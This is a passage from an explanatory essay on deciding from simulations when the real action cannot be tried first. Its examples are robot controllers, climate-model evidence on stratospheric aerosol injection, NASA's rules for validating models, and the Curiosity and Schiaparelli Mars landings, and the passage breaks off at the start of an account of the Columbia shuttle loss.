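The researchers then improved the crude simulator by giving Spot 6,000 random speed commands in an empty room and measuring how it moved. Controllers trained with these measurements took more efficient routes. Measuring the few quantities that affected the decision was probably a better use of effort than simulating every leg joint.

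### How many real trials come before a success

Roboticists call a transfer "zero-shot" when the controller has had no training on the real robot. The robot may still have failed on earlier attempts, and the engineers may have learned from them. The general procedure in Aljalbout and colleagues' survey, for example, ends with testing the controller in the real world, adjusting the simulator to match, and training again.

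Many of the published successes followed this pattern. OpenAI's earlier results with the block took months of repeated manual tuning. The researchers working on the waste-collecting vessel recommend repeated field trials to find out which errors matter. After their system missed too many objects in early tests on the real robot, Chua and colleagues lowered the confidence it required to recognise one. The final success rate on the real robot was 45.5 percent over 66 trials, against 53.9 percent in simulation. The size of the gap is uncertain because the simulated tests used other buildings and fewer kinds of object, and with 66 trials chance alone could shift the real figure by about 12 percentage points either way.

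A published success rate normally describes the finished controller, so it is likely to overstate how well a first version would do on its first real run. That first run is the only one that matters when an action can't be repeated. Researchers could measure first-run performance by freezing the controller before anyone tries it on the robot and reporting the result whether it succeeds or fails.

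Engineers can also tune a simulator on a related task they can repeat, much as NASA flew to lunar orbit before it attempted a landing. This helps only if the same simulator errors matter in both tasks. Even a small change may make a controller perform much worse. OpenAI's earlier block controller averaged 18.8 successes, but its average fell to 4 on the same task after the team modified the hand and its simulator.

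## Deciding from models alone: cooling the climate with aerosols

Roboticists can correct a simulator by watching a real robot fail, but there is only one climate to test on. Stratospheric aerosol injection is a proposal to cool the climate by adding reflective particles to the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. In most versions, aircraft would release sulphur dioxide, which turns within days or weeks into sulphate droplets that would reflect some sunlight back into space. The droplets typically stay up for 12 to 18 months, according to *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?* (Roberts, 2026), an interview with the head of Reflective, a non-profit that promotes research on the idea. The aircraft would therefore have to keep replacing them.

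Lazard (2026) writes in *Planetary Power* that past eruptions and a wide range of climate models both indicate that adding aerosols to the atmosphere would begin to lower the global temperature within months. The effects on rainfall and regional climates are much less clear, and nobody can find out by trying without exposing everyone to the result.

### What a small experiment leaves out

A balloon or aircraft can release a little sulphur dioxide and measure the droplets that form over the next few minutes or hours. This tests the nozzles and the early chemistry. In 2010 the climate scientist Alan Robock and three colleagues argued that such a test cannot answer the main questions, and that any test that could answer them would amount to deployment.

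One of their reasons was droplet growth. In a continuing programme, new sulphur enters air that already contains droplets, and much of it condenses on them. Larger droplets block less sunlight per tonne. If a mass *M* of liquid with density *ρ* forms droplets of radius *r*, their total cross-section is

[*M* ÷ (4/3 π*r*³*ρ*)] × π*r*² = 3*M* ÷ (4*ρr*)

For a given mass of sulphur, doubling the droplets' radius halves their total cross-section. This is only a rough guide to the cooling, because the droplets are about as small as the wavelength of light. Larger droplets also fall out sooner. The aircraft would have to deliver more sulphur to compensate, which would make the droplets larger still. Nobody can observe this without first creating a large, lasting cloud, and such a cloud would not stay in one place. When Robock's group simulated injections over the Arctic, the cooling reached as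 far south as 30°N and weakened the summer monsoons of Africa and Asia.

The other reason was that natural variations in the weather hide a small effect. The volcanoes Kasatochi and Sarychev released roughly 1.5 and 2 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide in 2008 and 2009, and scientists could not detect any effect on the climate. Robock and his colleagues concluded that a test would need a large injection for about a decade. Such a test would carry the same risks as the programme it was meant to assess. In simulations, injecting 5 million tonnes a year cooled the planet but also reduced summer rain in Africa and Asia, which could affect food and water for more than two billion people.

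### What a smaller, pulsed test could measure

In *Can we test geoengineering?* (2011), MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues replied that a smaller test could still be useful. They proposed switching the cooling on and off every few years and looking for climate changes that follow the same cycle. Greenhouse warming does not follow that cycle, so a pulsed effect is easier to detect than a small constant one.

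To estimate how long this would take, they ran twelve 500-year simulations in a climate model called HadCM3L, brightening and dimming the Sun in cycles of 2 to 64 years. They measured the strength of a test by its forcing, the change in absorbed sunlight in watts per square metre. For comparison, doubling the carbon dioxide in the air has a warming effect of about 3.7 watts per square metre. The error in the measured response, as a fraction of the response itself, is

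relative error = 1 ÷ (*s* × *u* × √*N*)

where *u* is the forcing, *N* is the length of the test in years, and *s* shows how strongly a quantity responds compared with its natural variation. Halving the forcing makes the test four times as long. Their values of *s* give these times for an error of 50 percent:

| Quantity | *s* | Years at 1 watt per square metre | Years at 0.4 watts per square metre |
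|---|---|---|---|
| Global temperature | 0.83 | 6 | 36 |
| Rainfall over all land | 0.66 | 9 | 57 |
| Temperature over India | 0.33 | 37 | 230 |
| Rainfall over India | 0.27 | 55 | 343 |

The error here is one standard deviation, so the true response would still lie outside it about a third of the time.

A less precise measurement can rule out large underestimates of the temperature response. MacMynowski and colleagues calculate that a ten-year test at 0.4 watts would show, with 90 percent confidence, that the response to a forcing as large as that from doubled carbon dioxide was no more than 1.5°C above the estimate. But at the scale of a few hundred kilometres, even a 1-watt test would need more than 50 years to detect a temperature change over most of the planet.

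Robock's claim that only full-scale deployment can test the idea therefore seems too strong for global temperature, but the reply comes close to confirming it for rainfall over India. The simulations also dimmed the Sun instead of adding droplets, so they can't show how droplets would grow. MacMynowski and colleagues accept that a short test could never reveal slow changes, such as those in ocean circulation.

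### How modellers produce the evidence

Since nobody has run such a test, nearly all the evidence on regional effects comes from simulations. In the Geoengineering Model Intercomparison Project, or GeoMIP, research groups run the same experiments in different climate models. *The Geoengineering Model Intercomparison Project (GeoMIP) contribution to CMIP7* (Visioni, Robock and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest set. In the main experiment, greenhouse gas emissions follow a medium-to-low path, and aerosol injections begin in 2035 at 30°N and 30°S, at a height of 21.5 kilometres. The injections hold each model's global temperature at its own average for 2020–2039, which the project treats as 1.5°C above the preindustrial level.

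A group prepares and runs the experiment roughly like this:

1. **Measure the model's sensitivity.** The group injects 12 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year at one latitude for at least ten years and records the cooling.
2. **Set the controller.** From that result it calculates how much sulphur dioxide to add for each degree that the simulated world is too warm.
3. **Run the scenario.** The controller compares the temperature with the target as the run proceeds and adjusts the injections, taking account of earlier misses.
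4. **Repeat it.** The project suggests three runs with slightly different starting conditions.

Suppose 12 million tonnes a year cools a model by 1°C, and the simulated world is 0.1°C too warm. The controller adds 1.2 million tonnes. If the droplets are half as effective as expected, this closes only half the gap, so the controller adds more. It can reach the right temperature even if its estimate of the droplets' strength is wrong, although the extra sulphur may have side effects.

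The repeated runs, called an ensemble, separate the effect of the aerosols from chance. Weather is chaotic, so tiny differences soon produce different storms and droughts. *Assessing the stratospheric temperature response to volcanic sulfate injections by Mt. Pinatubo* (Perny, Sukhodolov and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of volcano simulations in which one group created its ensemble by changing a setting for snow formation by 0.0001 percent for a single month. Averaging many runs cancels much of the chance variation, but three runs are few for something as variable as regional rain.

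### Where the models differ

The models consistently show that aerosols would cool the planet, and that steady, fairly even cooling could reduce important climate risks, though not equally everywhere. Their results differ on how much sulphur this would take and who would be affected in which ways.

| Subject | Differences between models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Droplet physics | About a factor of two on basic processes | Roberts |
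| Sulphur needed if aircraft inject near 60° latitude instead of 30° | 1.56 to 1.76 times as much, across four models | Visioni and colleagues |
| Pattern of cooling from injections at 30° | One model cools the Northern Hemisphere too much, while two leave the Arctic too warm | Visioni and colleagues |
| Heating of the stratosphere after an eruption | Usually larger than the effect, within one model, of varying the sulphur from 5 to 10 million tonnes or changing its height | Perny and colleagues |
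| Regional rainfall | In some regions, disagreement over whether it rises or falls | Lazard |

The injections near 60° represent an early programme that might use modified existing aircraft. But the experiment releases the sulphur at 15 kilometres, and large airliners reach 13 at most. In test runs, releasing 12 million tonnes at 13 kilometres cooled the planet by 0.6°C, compared with 1.0°C at 15 kilometres, so a programme limited to today's airliners would need considerably more sulphur for the same cooling.

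A more elaborate controller can correct some of the uneven cooling by varying the injections at four latitudes. It manages the global average temperature and the temperature differences between the hemispheres and between the equator and the poles. The balance between hemispheres matters because the tropical rain belt shifts towards the warmer one. However, the best way to divide the injections among the latitudes varies from model to model, and four adjustable injections cannot set every country's rainfall separately.

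Rain also depends on more than surface temperature. Sulphate droplets absorb heat and warm the stratosphere, which changes how the air below circulates. *Direct Radiative Impacts of Stratospheric Aerosols on the Tropical Troposphere* (2025) examines how aerosols alter tropical clouds and rain independently of surface cooling, using simulations detailed enough to represent individual storm systems. A controller that measures only surface temperature could meet its target exactly without detecting such changes.

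### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

Some of the agreement between the models comes from the design of the experiments. A controller keeps every model in the main GeoMIP experiment close to the same temperature target. All the runs also assume a steady programme that follows one plan for decades. This is sensible for finding out how the models differ, but the runs can't show what happens if governments quarrel and interrupt the injections.

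Models share components too. Those that cannot simulate droplet formation may use droplets calculated by another model, CESM2-WACCM6, and if those droplets are too small, every model that uses them will have the same error. Two of the models that Perny and colleagues compare, ECHAM5-HAM and SOCOL-AERv2, are built on the same model of the atmosphere. Those two and at least two others move gases and particles with a method from a single 1996 paper. Agreement among these four is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among four independent models would be.

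Suppose each model's error has a shared part and a part of its own, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. The error in the average of *n* models then has a standard deviation of

√(0.5² + 0.5² ÷ *n*)

This is 0.71 for one model and 0.56 for four, and it never falls below 0.5. The spread between models reflects only the part they do not share. Reflective plans to add up to ten models to GeoMIP, which would help most if the new models represented droplets and air movement differently from the existing ones.

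Comparisons with real eruptions have exposed errors that models share. Perny and colleagues report that models tend to make the cloud from the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo too thick, and then remove its droplets too quickly. The excess thickness may come from leaving out volcanic ash, which removed 43 percent of the sulphur from the 2014 eruption of Kelud. Aircraft would inject no ash, so that omission might not matter for a cooling programme. Removing droplets too quickly would still affect estimates of how much sulphur the aircraft have to carry.

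### Pinatubo as a check

The June 1991 eruption of Pinatubo, in the Philippines, is the best natural test available. It put between 10 and 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere. Most estimates of the resulting cooling range up to about 0.5°C, although a recent one is 0.2°C. The lower stratosphere over the tropics warmed by as much as 2 to 3°C. Perny and colleagues found that the average of their models matched this warming well.

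That validates only part of the forecast, because the modellers supplied the sea temperatures in advance and made the main tropical winds match the observed ones. The runs therefore tested how the models simulated the stratosphere, but could not show whether they would have predicted the surface cooling. Individual models also differed widely despite the good average, so Perny and colleagues warn against relying on one or a few.

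A brief pulse also differs from decades of injection. Pinatubo's sulphur entered fairly clean air, with few older droplets for it to collect on and enlarge, so the eruption probably makes sulphur look more effective per tonne than it would be in a continuing programme. The cloud also disappeared before the oceans had fully cooled, so the eruption understates the cooling that such a programme would eventually cause.

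By contrast, a short pulse exaggerates the effect on rain per degree of cooling. Land cools faster than the sea, and monsoons depend on the contrast between them, so a short pulse disturbs rainfall a great deal while barely changing the global temperature. In MacMynowski and colleagues' model, rainfall over India changed about seven times as much per degree of global cooling in a two-year cycle as under slow, sustained forcing. The weak Asian monsoon of 1992 therefore probably exaggerates how much rain would be lost per degree under a long programme. An on-off test would have the same flaw if its pulses were too short.

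Researchers can study some of these differences by simulation. GeoMIP asks modelling groups to simulate injecting 12 million tonnes all at once on 1 January and compare the result with injecting the same yearly amount continuously. The next large eruption would provide better evidence, if instruments reached it in time. Reflective's *SAI Research Roadmap* includes preparing a rapid response for that purpose. Without good observations, much of that evidence would be lost, as evidence about fallout was in the Ivy Mike test.

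### Termination shock

Aerosols mask warming without removing the greenhouse gases that cause it. If the injections stopped, the droplets would fall out of the air and the masked warming would appear much faster than it would have built up without the injections, an effect called termination shock. In an earlier version of GeoMIP's main experiment, the aerosols masked about 1.4°C of warming by 2065–2084. The new set of experiments includes a run that stops all injections at the end of 2084 and follows the climate for at least 15 years.

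The shock would need a long interruption. If droplets last 12 months on average and fall out at a steady rate, the share left after *t* months is

e^(−*t*/12)

| Months without injections | Share left if droplets last 12 months | Share left if they last 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78% | 85% |
| 6 | 61% | 72% |
| 12 | 37% | 51% |

A strike or a grounded fleet would do little harm if flights resumed within a few months. Countries facing sudden heat would have a strong reason to resume them, and several could keep spare aircraft ready. An interruption would cause the full shock only if something prevented all of those countries from flying for longer than that. This makes a shock less likely than the simulations alone might suggest, but a disaster large enough to stop them all, such as a major war, would also leave people poorly prepared to cope with rapid warming.

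A deliberate stop seems at least as plausible. If a severe drought followed the first injections, people might demand an immediate end to them, whether or not the injections had caused the drought. Reducing the injections slowly would avoid sudden warming, but any harm they were doing would continue in the meantime. Climate models can estimate how fast the warming would return, but not how governments would behave.

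### Preparations in late 2026

Reflective has divided the work before deployment into phases, with decision points between them on whether to continue. The figures are Reflective's own estimates.

| Phase | Time | Cost | Reduction in uncertainty about cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use existing evidence | 2–3 years | $30–75 million | No estimate |
| Small outdoor experiments on droplets | 4–8 years | $70–150 million | About 25% |
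| Track how aerosols spread around the globe | 4–11 years | $270 million–$1.14 billion | About 66% |
| Begin cooling and monitor it | Ongoing | Not yet known | No estimate |

The percentages refer to how much cooling the sulphur would produce. For monsoons, the plan relies on three to five years of modelling. The expensive outdoor work would therefore mainly reduce error in the predicted cooling, which a controller could correct anyway, though it would also improve the estimates of droplets and heating used in rainfall forecasts.

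Stardust Solutions, a private company, raised $60 million to develop a reflective non-sulphate particle, according to the Bulgarian news report *Блокиране на слънцето* (bglobal.bg). At the time, the company had tested the particle only indoors but hoped to begin outdoor experiments the following year. Three people affiliated with Stardust contributed to *Uptake of stratospheric species on minerals proposed for stratospheric aerosol injection* (2026), which examines how mineral particles take up stratospheric gases.

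Minerals such as calcite and alumina might heat the stratosphere less than sulphate does. But no volcano has put a lasting cloud of them there, so simulations of them lack even the imperfect check that Pinatubo provides for sulphate. GeoMIP's first planned simulations of these minerals will also leave out their detailed chemistry because it is so uncertain. *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (Kushnir, 2026) argues that engineered particles could help build the measuring tools that any decision would require.

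Governments have not agreed on rules for reflecting sunlight. The UN Environment Assembly has considered two resolutions on it and adopted neither. Lazard says the main countries' interests and strategies are unformed but changing quickly, and that states and companies are increasingly looking for a strategic advantage. A researcher featured in the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) thinks a rogue actor is unlikely to seize control of the climate.

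### Would a slow start make the choice correctable?

Governments could begin with a small injection and increase it only while the results looked acceptable, instead of choosing full deployment from models alone. This resembles the trial and error that Morone and Woodhouse describe. It would work well for some quantities, such as droplet size and the heating of the stratosphere, which aircraft, balloons and satellites can measure directly within months or a few years. As the cloud thickened, these measurements would gradually provide the test of droplet growth that a small experiment can't.

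The surface climate responds too slowly and noisily to show quickly which injection plan is under way. Petchetti and Visioni (2026), in *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies*, trained a program to distinguish five simulated plans using yearly temperature, rainfall and sea ice. In the simulations, all five plans began in 2035 and lowered the temperature from about 1.5 to 1.0°C above the preindustrial level over ten years. The program could tell them apart reliably only after 8 to 14 years. In its best year it identified 13 of 15 simulations correctly, but with data on only one variable in one region its accuracy never exceeded 60 percent. In earlier work with the same climate model, a similar program could detect within about a decade that aerosols were being injected at all.

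These times are probably optimistic, because the program learned from the same climate model that produced the test data. The real climate would differ from the model in unknown ways, and somebody might follow a plan that was not among the five.

MacMynowski and colleagues' formula gives a rough estimate of how accurately the climate's response could be measured during a gradual programme. Suppose the forcing rises by 0.04 watts per square metre each year and reaches 1 watt after 25 years. Each year's contribution to the measurement grows with the square of its forcing, so the 25 years together provide only about as much information as 9 years at full strength. By then the error would be about 40 percent for global temperature and 125 percent for rainfall over India. Reducing the rainfall error to 50 percent would take another 46 years at 1 watt. Even this calculation is optimistic, because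 it treats the whole injection as a pulsed test, and a steady increase is harder to separate from other slow changes.

A slow start therefore lets operators correct the total cooling, and it means that a sudden stop in the early years would cause little warming. It helps much less with regional rain, because the programme would reach full strength decades before anyone could measure its effect on rainfall in each region. Governments could increase the injections more slowly, but greenhouse warming would continue while they waited. Robock and his colleagues also expected the companies and workers involved to lobby to keep the programme going. They noted that even a major loss of harvests would be difficult to attribute to the aerosols, so if a government blamed the programme for a drought, it would be as hard for that government to prove the claim as for the operators to refute it.

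## Judging whether a simulation is good enough to act on

A government that chose to inject aerosols would rely on climate models that nobody can fully check beforehand. Engineers who land spacecraft on Mars face a milder version of this problem. They can test most parts of a landing on Earth but not the whole sequence, so they have to decide whether their simulations justify going ahead.

NASA wrote rules for using simulations in such decisions partly in response to the investigation into the 2003 breakup of the space shuttle Columbia. The latest edition, the *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), contains 43 requirements. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) covers the mathematics of comparing a model with reality.

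### A reviewer's procedure

Neither work is a checklist for actions that someone can take only once. A reviewer could combine them with the advice on catastrophic risks from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, to get a procedure like this:

1. State the decision and the error it can tolerate. In the Research Council's approach to validation, the intended use of a model determines how far its prediction may be from the real value. In Norman, Oklahoma, nine out of ten official forecasts of the next day's high were within 6°F. Assuming that tomorrow will be like today was accurate to within 14°F, which is good enough for packing a coat but not for protecting an orchard from frost.
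2. Verify the code. Run it on problems with known answers, and check that smaller time steps give the same result. Ord and colleagues mention a standard Java search routine with an error that went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only with very large lists. They also recall the Mars orbiter that NASA lost in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric. NASA's standard now requires developers to record their units.
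3. Validate against data that nobody used to build the model. Somebody has to set these measurements aside from the start, before engineers use the rest to adjust the model's settings, which NASA calls calibration.
4. Mark where the action leaves the validated range. For each important input, such as speed or temperature, write down the range that the tests covered and the value expected in the action.
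5. Quantify the uncertainty. Vary the inputs to see which ones change the result most, then run the worst plausible combinations as well as random ones.
6. Invite an independent attack. Ord and colleagues suggest that a blue team estimate the risk as objectively as it can while a red team tries to demonstrate a danger, with repeated rounds of mutual criticism. Modellers who hope for a particular answer tend to find it.
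7. Fix the stop conditions in advance. Before anyone sees the results, write down which findings would delay or cancel the action.

Much of NASA's standard is about disclosure. NASA's software engineering handbook quotes an earlier edition of the standard as requiring engineers to document whatever they did and, if they did nothing, to document that clearly. Engineers can follow such a rule and still produce a poor model, but the decision-maker can at least see what nobody checked.

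### Where the tested range ends

The Research Council illustrates extrapolation with falling balls. Suppose engineers have timed a bowling ball, a basketball and a baseball falling from heights of up to 60 metres, and want to predict how long a softball will take to fall 100 metres. Their model includes gravity and air resistance, but the strength of gravity (which a real engineer would know) and a friction coefficient are uncertain.

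A rough model may be enough if the decision is undemanding. Without air resistance, the fall takes about 4.5 seconds:

√(2 × 100 ÷ 9.8) ≈ 4.5

If the engineers only need to know whether the softball will take more than 10 seconds, very loose guesses for both settings may be enough. For a more precise answer, they can use the measured drops to narrow the settings, which also narrows the predicted range for the softball.

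But nobody has dropped a softball, or dropped anything from above 60 metres. The softball's size and density lie between those of the other three balls, which is some reassurance. However, air resistance also depends on how smooth a ball is, and the model uses one friction coefficient for all of them. The narrow range is correct only if that simplification holds for a softball at a higher speed. The Research Council says that how much to widen the range to allow for this is an open question, so a reviewer has to rely on judgement.

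NASA's standard distinguishes a model's domain of validation, where its results compare well with reference data, from the wider range in which it still produces results. A program may not warn users when they leave the domain of validation. The standard also allows the reference data to come from a similar system or a more detailed simulation. "Validated" can therefore mean only that two programs agree, so a reviewer should ask what the model was compared with.

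### What a clean record of runs can prove

Suppose a simulated landing succeeds in every one of *N* runs. If the simulated failure rate is *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − *p*)^*N*

The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent. Any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95 percent of the time. Solving for *p* gives

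*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*N*) ≈ 3 ÷ *N*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.03 percent. A single failure among the 10,000 would raise it to about 0.047 percent.

The rule also helps explain why people turn to simulation. Showing that a failure rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure. A computer can easily simulate that many Mars landings, but it is impossible to attempt them all with real landers.

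The bound applies only to the simulated landing under conditions like those in the runs, so engineers still need to estimate the chance that the simulation is wrong.

### Adding the chance that the model is wrong

Ord and colleagues start from the fact that a risk calculation gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the probability that matters is

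P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is one chance in a thousand that the report contains a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it does. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

The same formula can be applied to the 10,000 clean runs. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that the simulation contains a decisive structural error, and that the action would fail half the time if it does. The total risk is then at most about

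0.98 × 0.0003 + 0.02 × 0.5 ≈ 0.0103

or 1.03 percent. The possible structural error accounts for 1 percentage point of this, and the simulated failures for only 0.03.

| Clean runs | Upper bound inside the model | Total, with a 2% chance of structural error | Total, with a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3.94% | 3.05% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1.29% | 0.35% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 1.03% | 0.08% |
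| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 1.00% | 0.05% |

The first thousand runs are clearly worthwhile. But when the chance of structural error is 2 percent, going from 10,000 runs to a million barely changes the total risk, whereas halving that chance would cut the total to about 0.53 percent. Once the runs show no failures, engineers should usually spend their remaining time looking for things the model leaves out. These totals are rough ceilings, not measured probabilities, because they combine a statistical bound with two guesses.

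When a risk estimate is already close to zero, doubt about the model raises it, because almost any other value is higher. By the same reasoning, doubt should lower an estimate that is close to certainty. For moderate risks, Ord and colleagues accept that doubt could just as well mean the real risk is lower.

Cautious assumptions, like those in the 1946 calculation about igniting the atmosphere, don't remove the problem either.

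The calculated risk of a disaster can be far smaller than the risk that comes from the possibility that the calculation is flawed. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal paper, recounts that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, speaking at Oxford, mentioned probabilities below 10^−40. Even if there were only a one-in-a-million chance that such an argument was flawed, and a one-in-a-million chance of disaster if it was, the total would be 10^−12, which is still tiny but 10^28 times larger than 10^−40.

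### Where a figure like 2 percent could come from

Nobody can read the chance of a structural error off the simulation itself. Ord and colleagues look for it in records of how often careful people make mistakes:

- Journals formally retracted about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers. A statistical model suggests that the rate would be between 0.1 and 1 percent if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious error is probably higher.
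- Hospital staff give the wrong dose in roughly 1 to 2 percent of cases, although lives depend on the arithmetic. Ord and colleagues guess that risk analysts make about one error per thousand simple calculations.
- In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of the statistical results contained errors, largely from rounding and copying.

These records come from very different kinds of work, and most of the errors were probably harmless. A more direct method is to count the steps in the argument. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, physicists used an argument with about 30 steps to estimate the risk that it would create a form of matter that could consume the Earth. They put the risk below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument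 was about 0.3 percent, over a million times the risk they had calculated.

The argument was flawed because it relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions, and people could only ever observe a planet that had survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out when the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw did not change the conclusion.

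Ord and colleagues also suggest dividing the question into three parts: whether the underlying theory is adequate, whether the model applies it adequately, and whether the calculations are correct. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because the theory of his day did not include radioactive heating. At Castle Bravo, by contrast, the physicists had an adequate theory but left a reaction out of their model. If a reviewer is 99.9 percent sure of the theory, 99 percent sure of the model and 99 percent sure of the calculations, the chance that all three are sound is

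0.999 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.979

This leaves about a 2 percent chance of a flaw. The reviewer still had to guess three numbers, but each is easier to argue about than the total.

The evidence for such a figure is likely to be weak. By the rule of three, establishing with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 2 percent of comparable simulations contain a decisive error would take about 150 simulations, each later checked against reality and found free of such errors. No kind of unrepeatable action has a record like that. Famous failures can't be used to estimate the rate either, because people remember them for having failed.

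A reviewer should therefore try several values for the chance of structural error. In the example, a value of 0.5 percent gives a total risk of about 0.28 percent, and 10 percent gives about 5 percent. If the action would be acceptable at a total risk of 5 percent, reviewers don't need to agree on which value is right. If it is acceptable only at 0.28 percent, the decision depends on the chance of structural error, which no one can measure.

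An independent argument can reduce the risk much more than extra runs can. If one argument has a 2 percent chance of a decisive flaw and another has a 10 percent chance, the chance that both fail is only 0.2 percent, provided their flaws are unrelated. Physicists used this approach when critics feared that the Large Hadron Collider might create a black hole. They argued that any such black hole would evaporate almost immediately. If it did not, it would probably keep its electric charge, so the Earth would already have trapped similar ones made by cosmic rays. If that was wrong too, black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

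Ord and colleagues praised this work but did not think it should settle the question. They supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider. Even if the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, staying within that limit would require the chance of destroying the Earth, given a flaw, to be below 0.15 percent. They saw no basis for assuming it was that low.

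### Curiosity: trusting a landing from its tested parts

NASA's rover Curiosity landed on Mars in August 2012. A heat shield, a supersonic parachute and rockets slowed it, and a hovering rocket stage then lowered it to the surface on cables. Engineers could not try the full sequence on Earth, where gravity is more than two and a half times as strong and the air about a hundred times as dense.

They relied on a simulation of the whole descent, built from separate models of the atmosphere, the parachute, the sensors and so on. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), a report by the inspector general of the European Space Agency (ESA) on a later crash, describes this as the standard method on both sides of the Atlantic. Engineers run the simulation many times with randomly varied conditions, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation, and use the results to set safety margins. Tolker-Nielsen warns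 that one mistake in any of the separate models "can ruin everything".

The parachute was among the hardest parts to model. At supersonic speed the capsule leaves a turbulent wake, which makes the canopy swing and its open area repeatedly shrink and grow. According to Tolker-Nielsen, NASA has found that the resulting irregular forces increase steeply above 1.4 times the speed of sound and become severe at about twice that speed. NASA had data on these forces from wind tunnels and earlier flights. Spaceflight101's *Weak Simulations, Inadequate Software & Mismanagement caused Schiaparelli Crash Landing* reports that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) paid particular attention to how the capsule would rock under the parachute during Curiosity's landing.

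The landing is only modest evidence that the simulation was accurate. A landing with a 20 percent chance of failure would still succeed four times out of five. NASA landed a second rover, Perseverance, the same way in 2021, but two successes rule out only failure rates above about 78 percent with 95 percent confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/2)). Trust in the method therefore has to be based mostly on tests of the separate models in conditions close to those on Mars.

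### Schiaparelli: a parachute that moved too much

ESA's lander Schiaparelli, a trial for a later mission, reached Mars on 19 October 2016. Its engineers had checked the descent with the same kind of simulation as NASA, but their parachute model left out the canopy's sideways movement and the changes in its open area.

The parachute opened at 2.05 times the speed of sound, within the predicted range of 1.88 to 2.07. The capsule then rocked faster than its rotation sensor could measure, and one error led to another:

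1. The sensor raised a flag to show that it had reached its limit. The engineers believed that this flag would last 15 milliseconds, but it lasted much longer.
2. While the flag was up, the software assumed that the capsule was turning steadily at the limiting rate. In fact it was rocking back and forth. The software ended up with an error of about 165 degrees, as if the lander were almost upside down.
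3. The radar measured the distance to the ground correctly. To turn this into a height, the software multiplied it by the cosine of the lander's tilt. The cosine of 165 degrees is about −0.97, so the calculated height was negative.
4. A check showed that the radar and the other measurements disagreed. After five seconds the software used the radar anyway, because the lander could not land without it, and kept the false tilt.
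5. The software treated the lander as already below its release height. It dropped the parachute and fired the braking rockets for only three seconds.

Schiaparelli was then about 3.7 kilometres up. It fell for 34 seconds and hit the ground at roughly 150 metres per second.

The size of the error depended on how long the flag lasted. At 150 degrees per second, for example, 15 milliseconds of false turning adds only about 2 degrees of error, whereas an error of 165 degrees takes more than a second to build up. The inquiry concluded that the landing would probably have succeeded if the flag had lasted the expected 15 milliseconds. Nobody had measured the flag's duration when accepting the sensor from the supplier, or tested after delivery how the sensor behaved at its limit.

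Before launch, a few of the simulated descents produced rotation rates above 150 degrees per second, which was a warning. The engineers did not investigate how the lander would behave if several unfavourable conditions occurred together in such a case. Tolker-Nielsen therefore recommends adding deliberate worst-case analysis to Monte Carlo simulation. Even a large set of random runs may seldom combine the worst values of several inputs.

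After the crash, JPL simulated Schiaparelli's parachute with its own more detailed model, and in a significant number of runs the rotation exceeded the sensor's limit. The project had needed this independent check before launch. It would have been feasible then, because NASA engineers had published a paper in March 2013, three years before Schiaparelli took off, on the parachute models for Curiosity's landing. A JPL engineer sat on the inquiry board, so the board was not completely impartial in its favourable view of NASA's methods, but measurements from the real descent support its criticism of the European model.

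A full-scale test would not necessarily have helped. ESA had cancelled a high-altitude drop test of the parachute, but it would have taken place at subsonic speed, and the inquiry board agreed that it would not have revealed the problem. Someone who checked only whether the parachute had been tested, and not at what speed, could have been wrongly reassured.

The software could also have tolerated the modelling error. Tolker-Nielsen recommends simple plausibility checks, such as rejecting a negative altitude or a drop from 3.7 kilometres to below ground within a second. Like the Apollo controllers' rule for computer alarms, these checks would work whatever had caused the fault. They reduce the chance that a wrong model leads to failure. That chance was 50 percent in the earlier example, and it can be easier to lower than the chance that the model is wrong.

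A successful landing would probably have left the parachute model's faults undiscovered. Wall's *European Mars Lander Crashed Due to Data Glitch, ESA Concludes* reports that Jan Woerner, then ESA's director general, said much the same after the inquiry. If the landing had succeeded, ESA might have used the flawed model for the next lander with more confidence than before.

### Columbia: a warning from outside the data

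Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003. Less than 90 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam from the external fuel tank hit its left wing. According to the investigators' account on the news site Spaceflight Now, no camera had a clear view of the impact. One was no longer tracking the shuttle, another was out of focus, and a third showed only the upper side of the wing.

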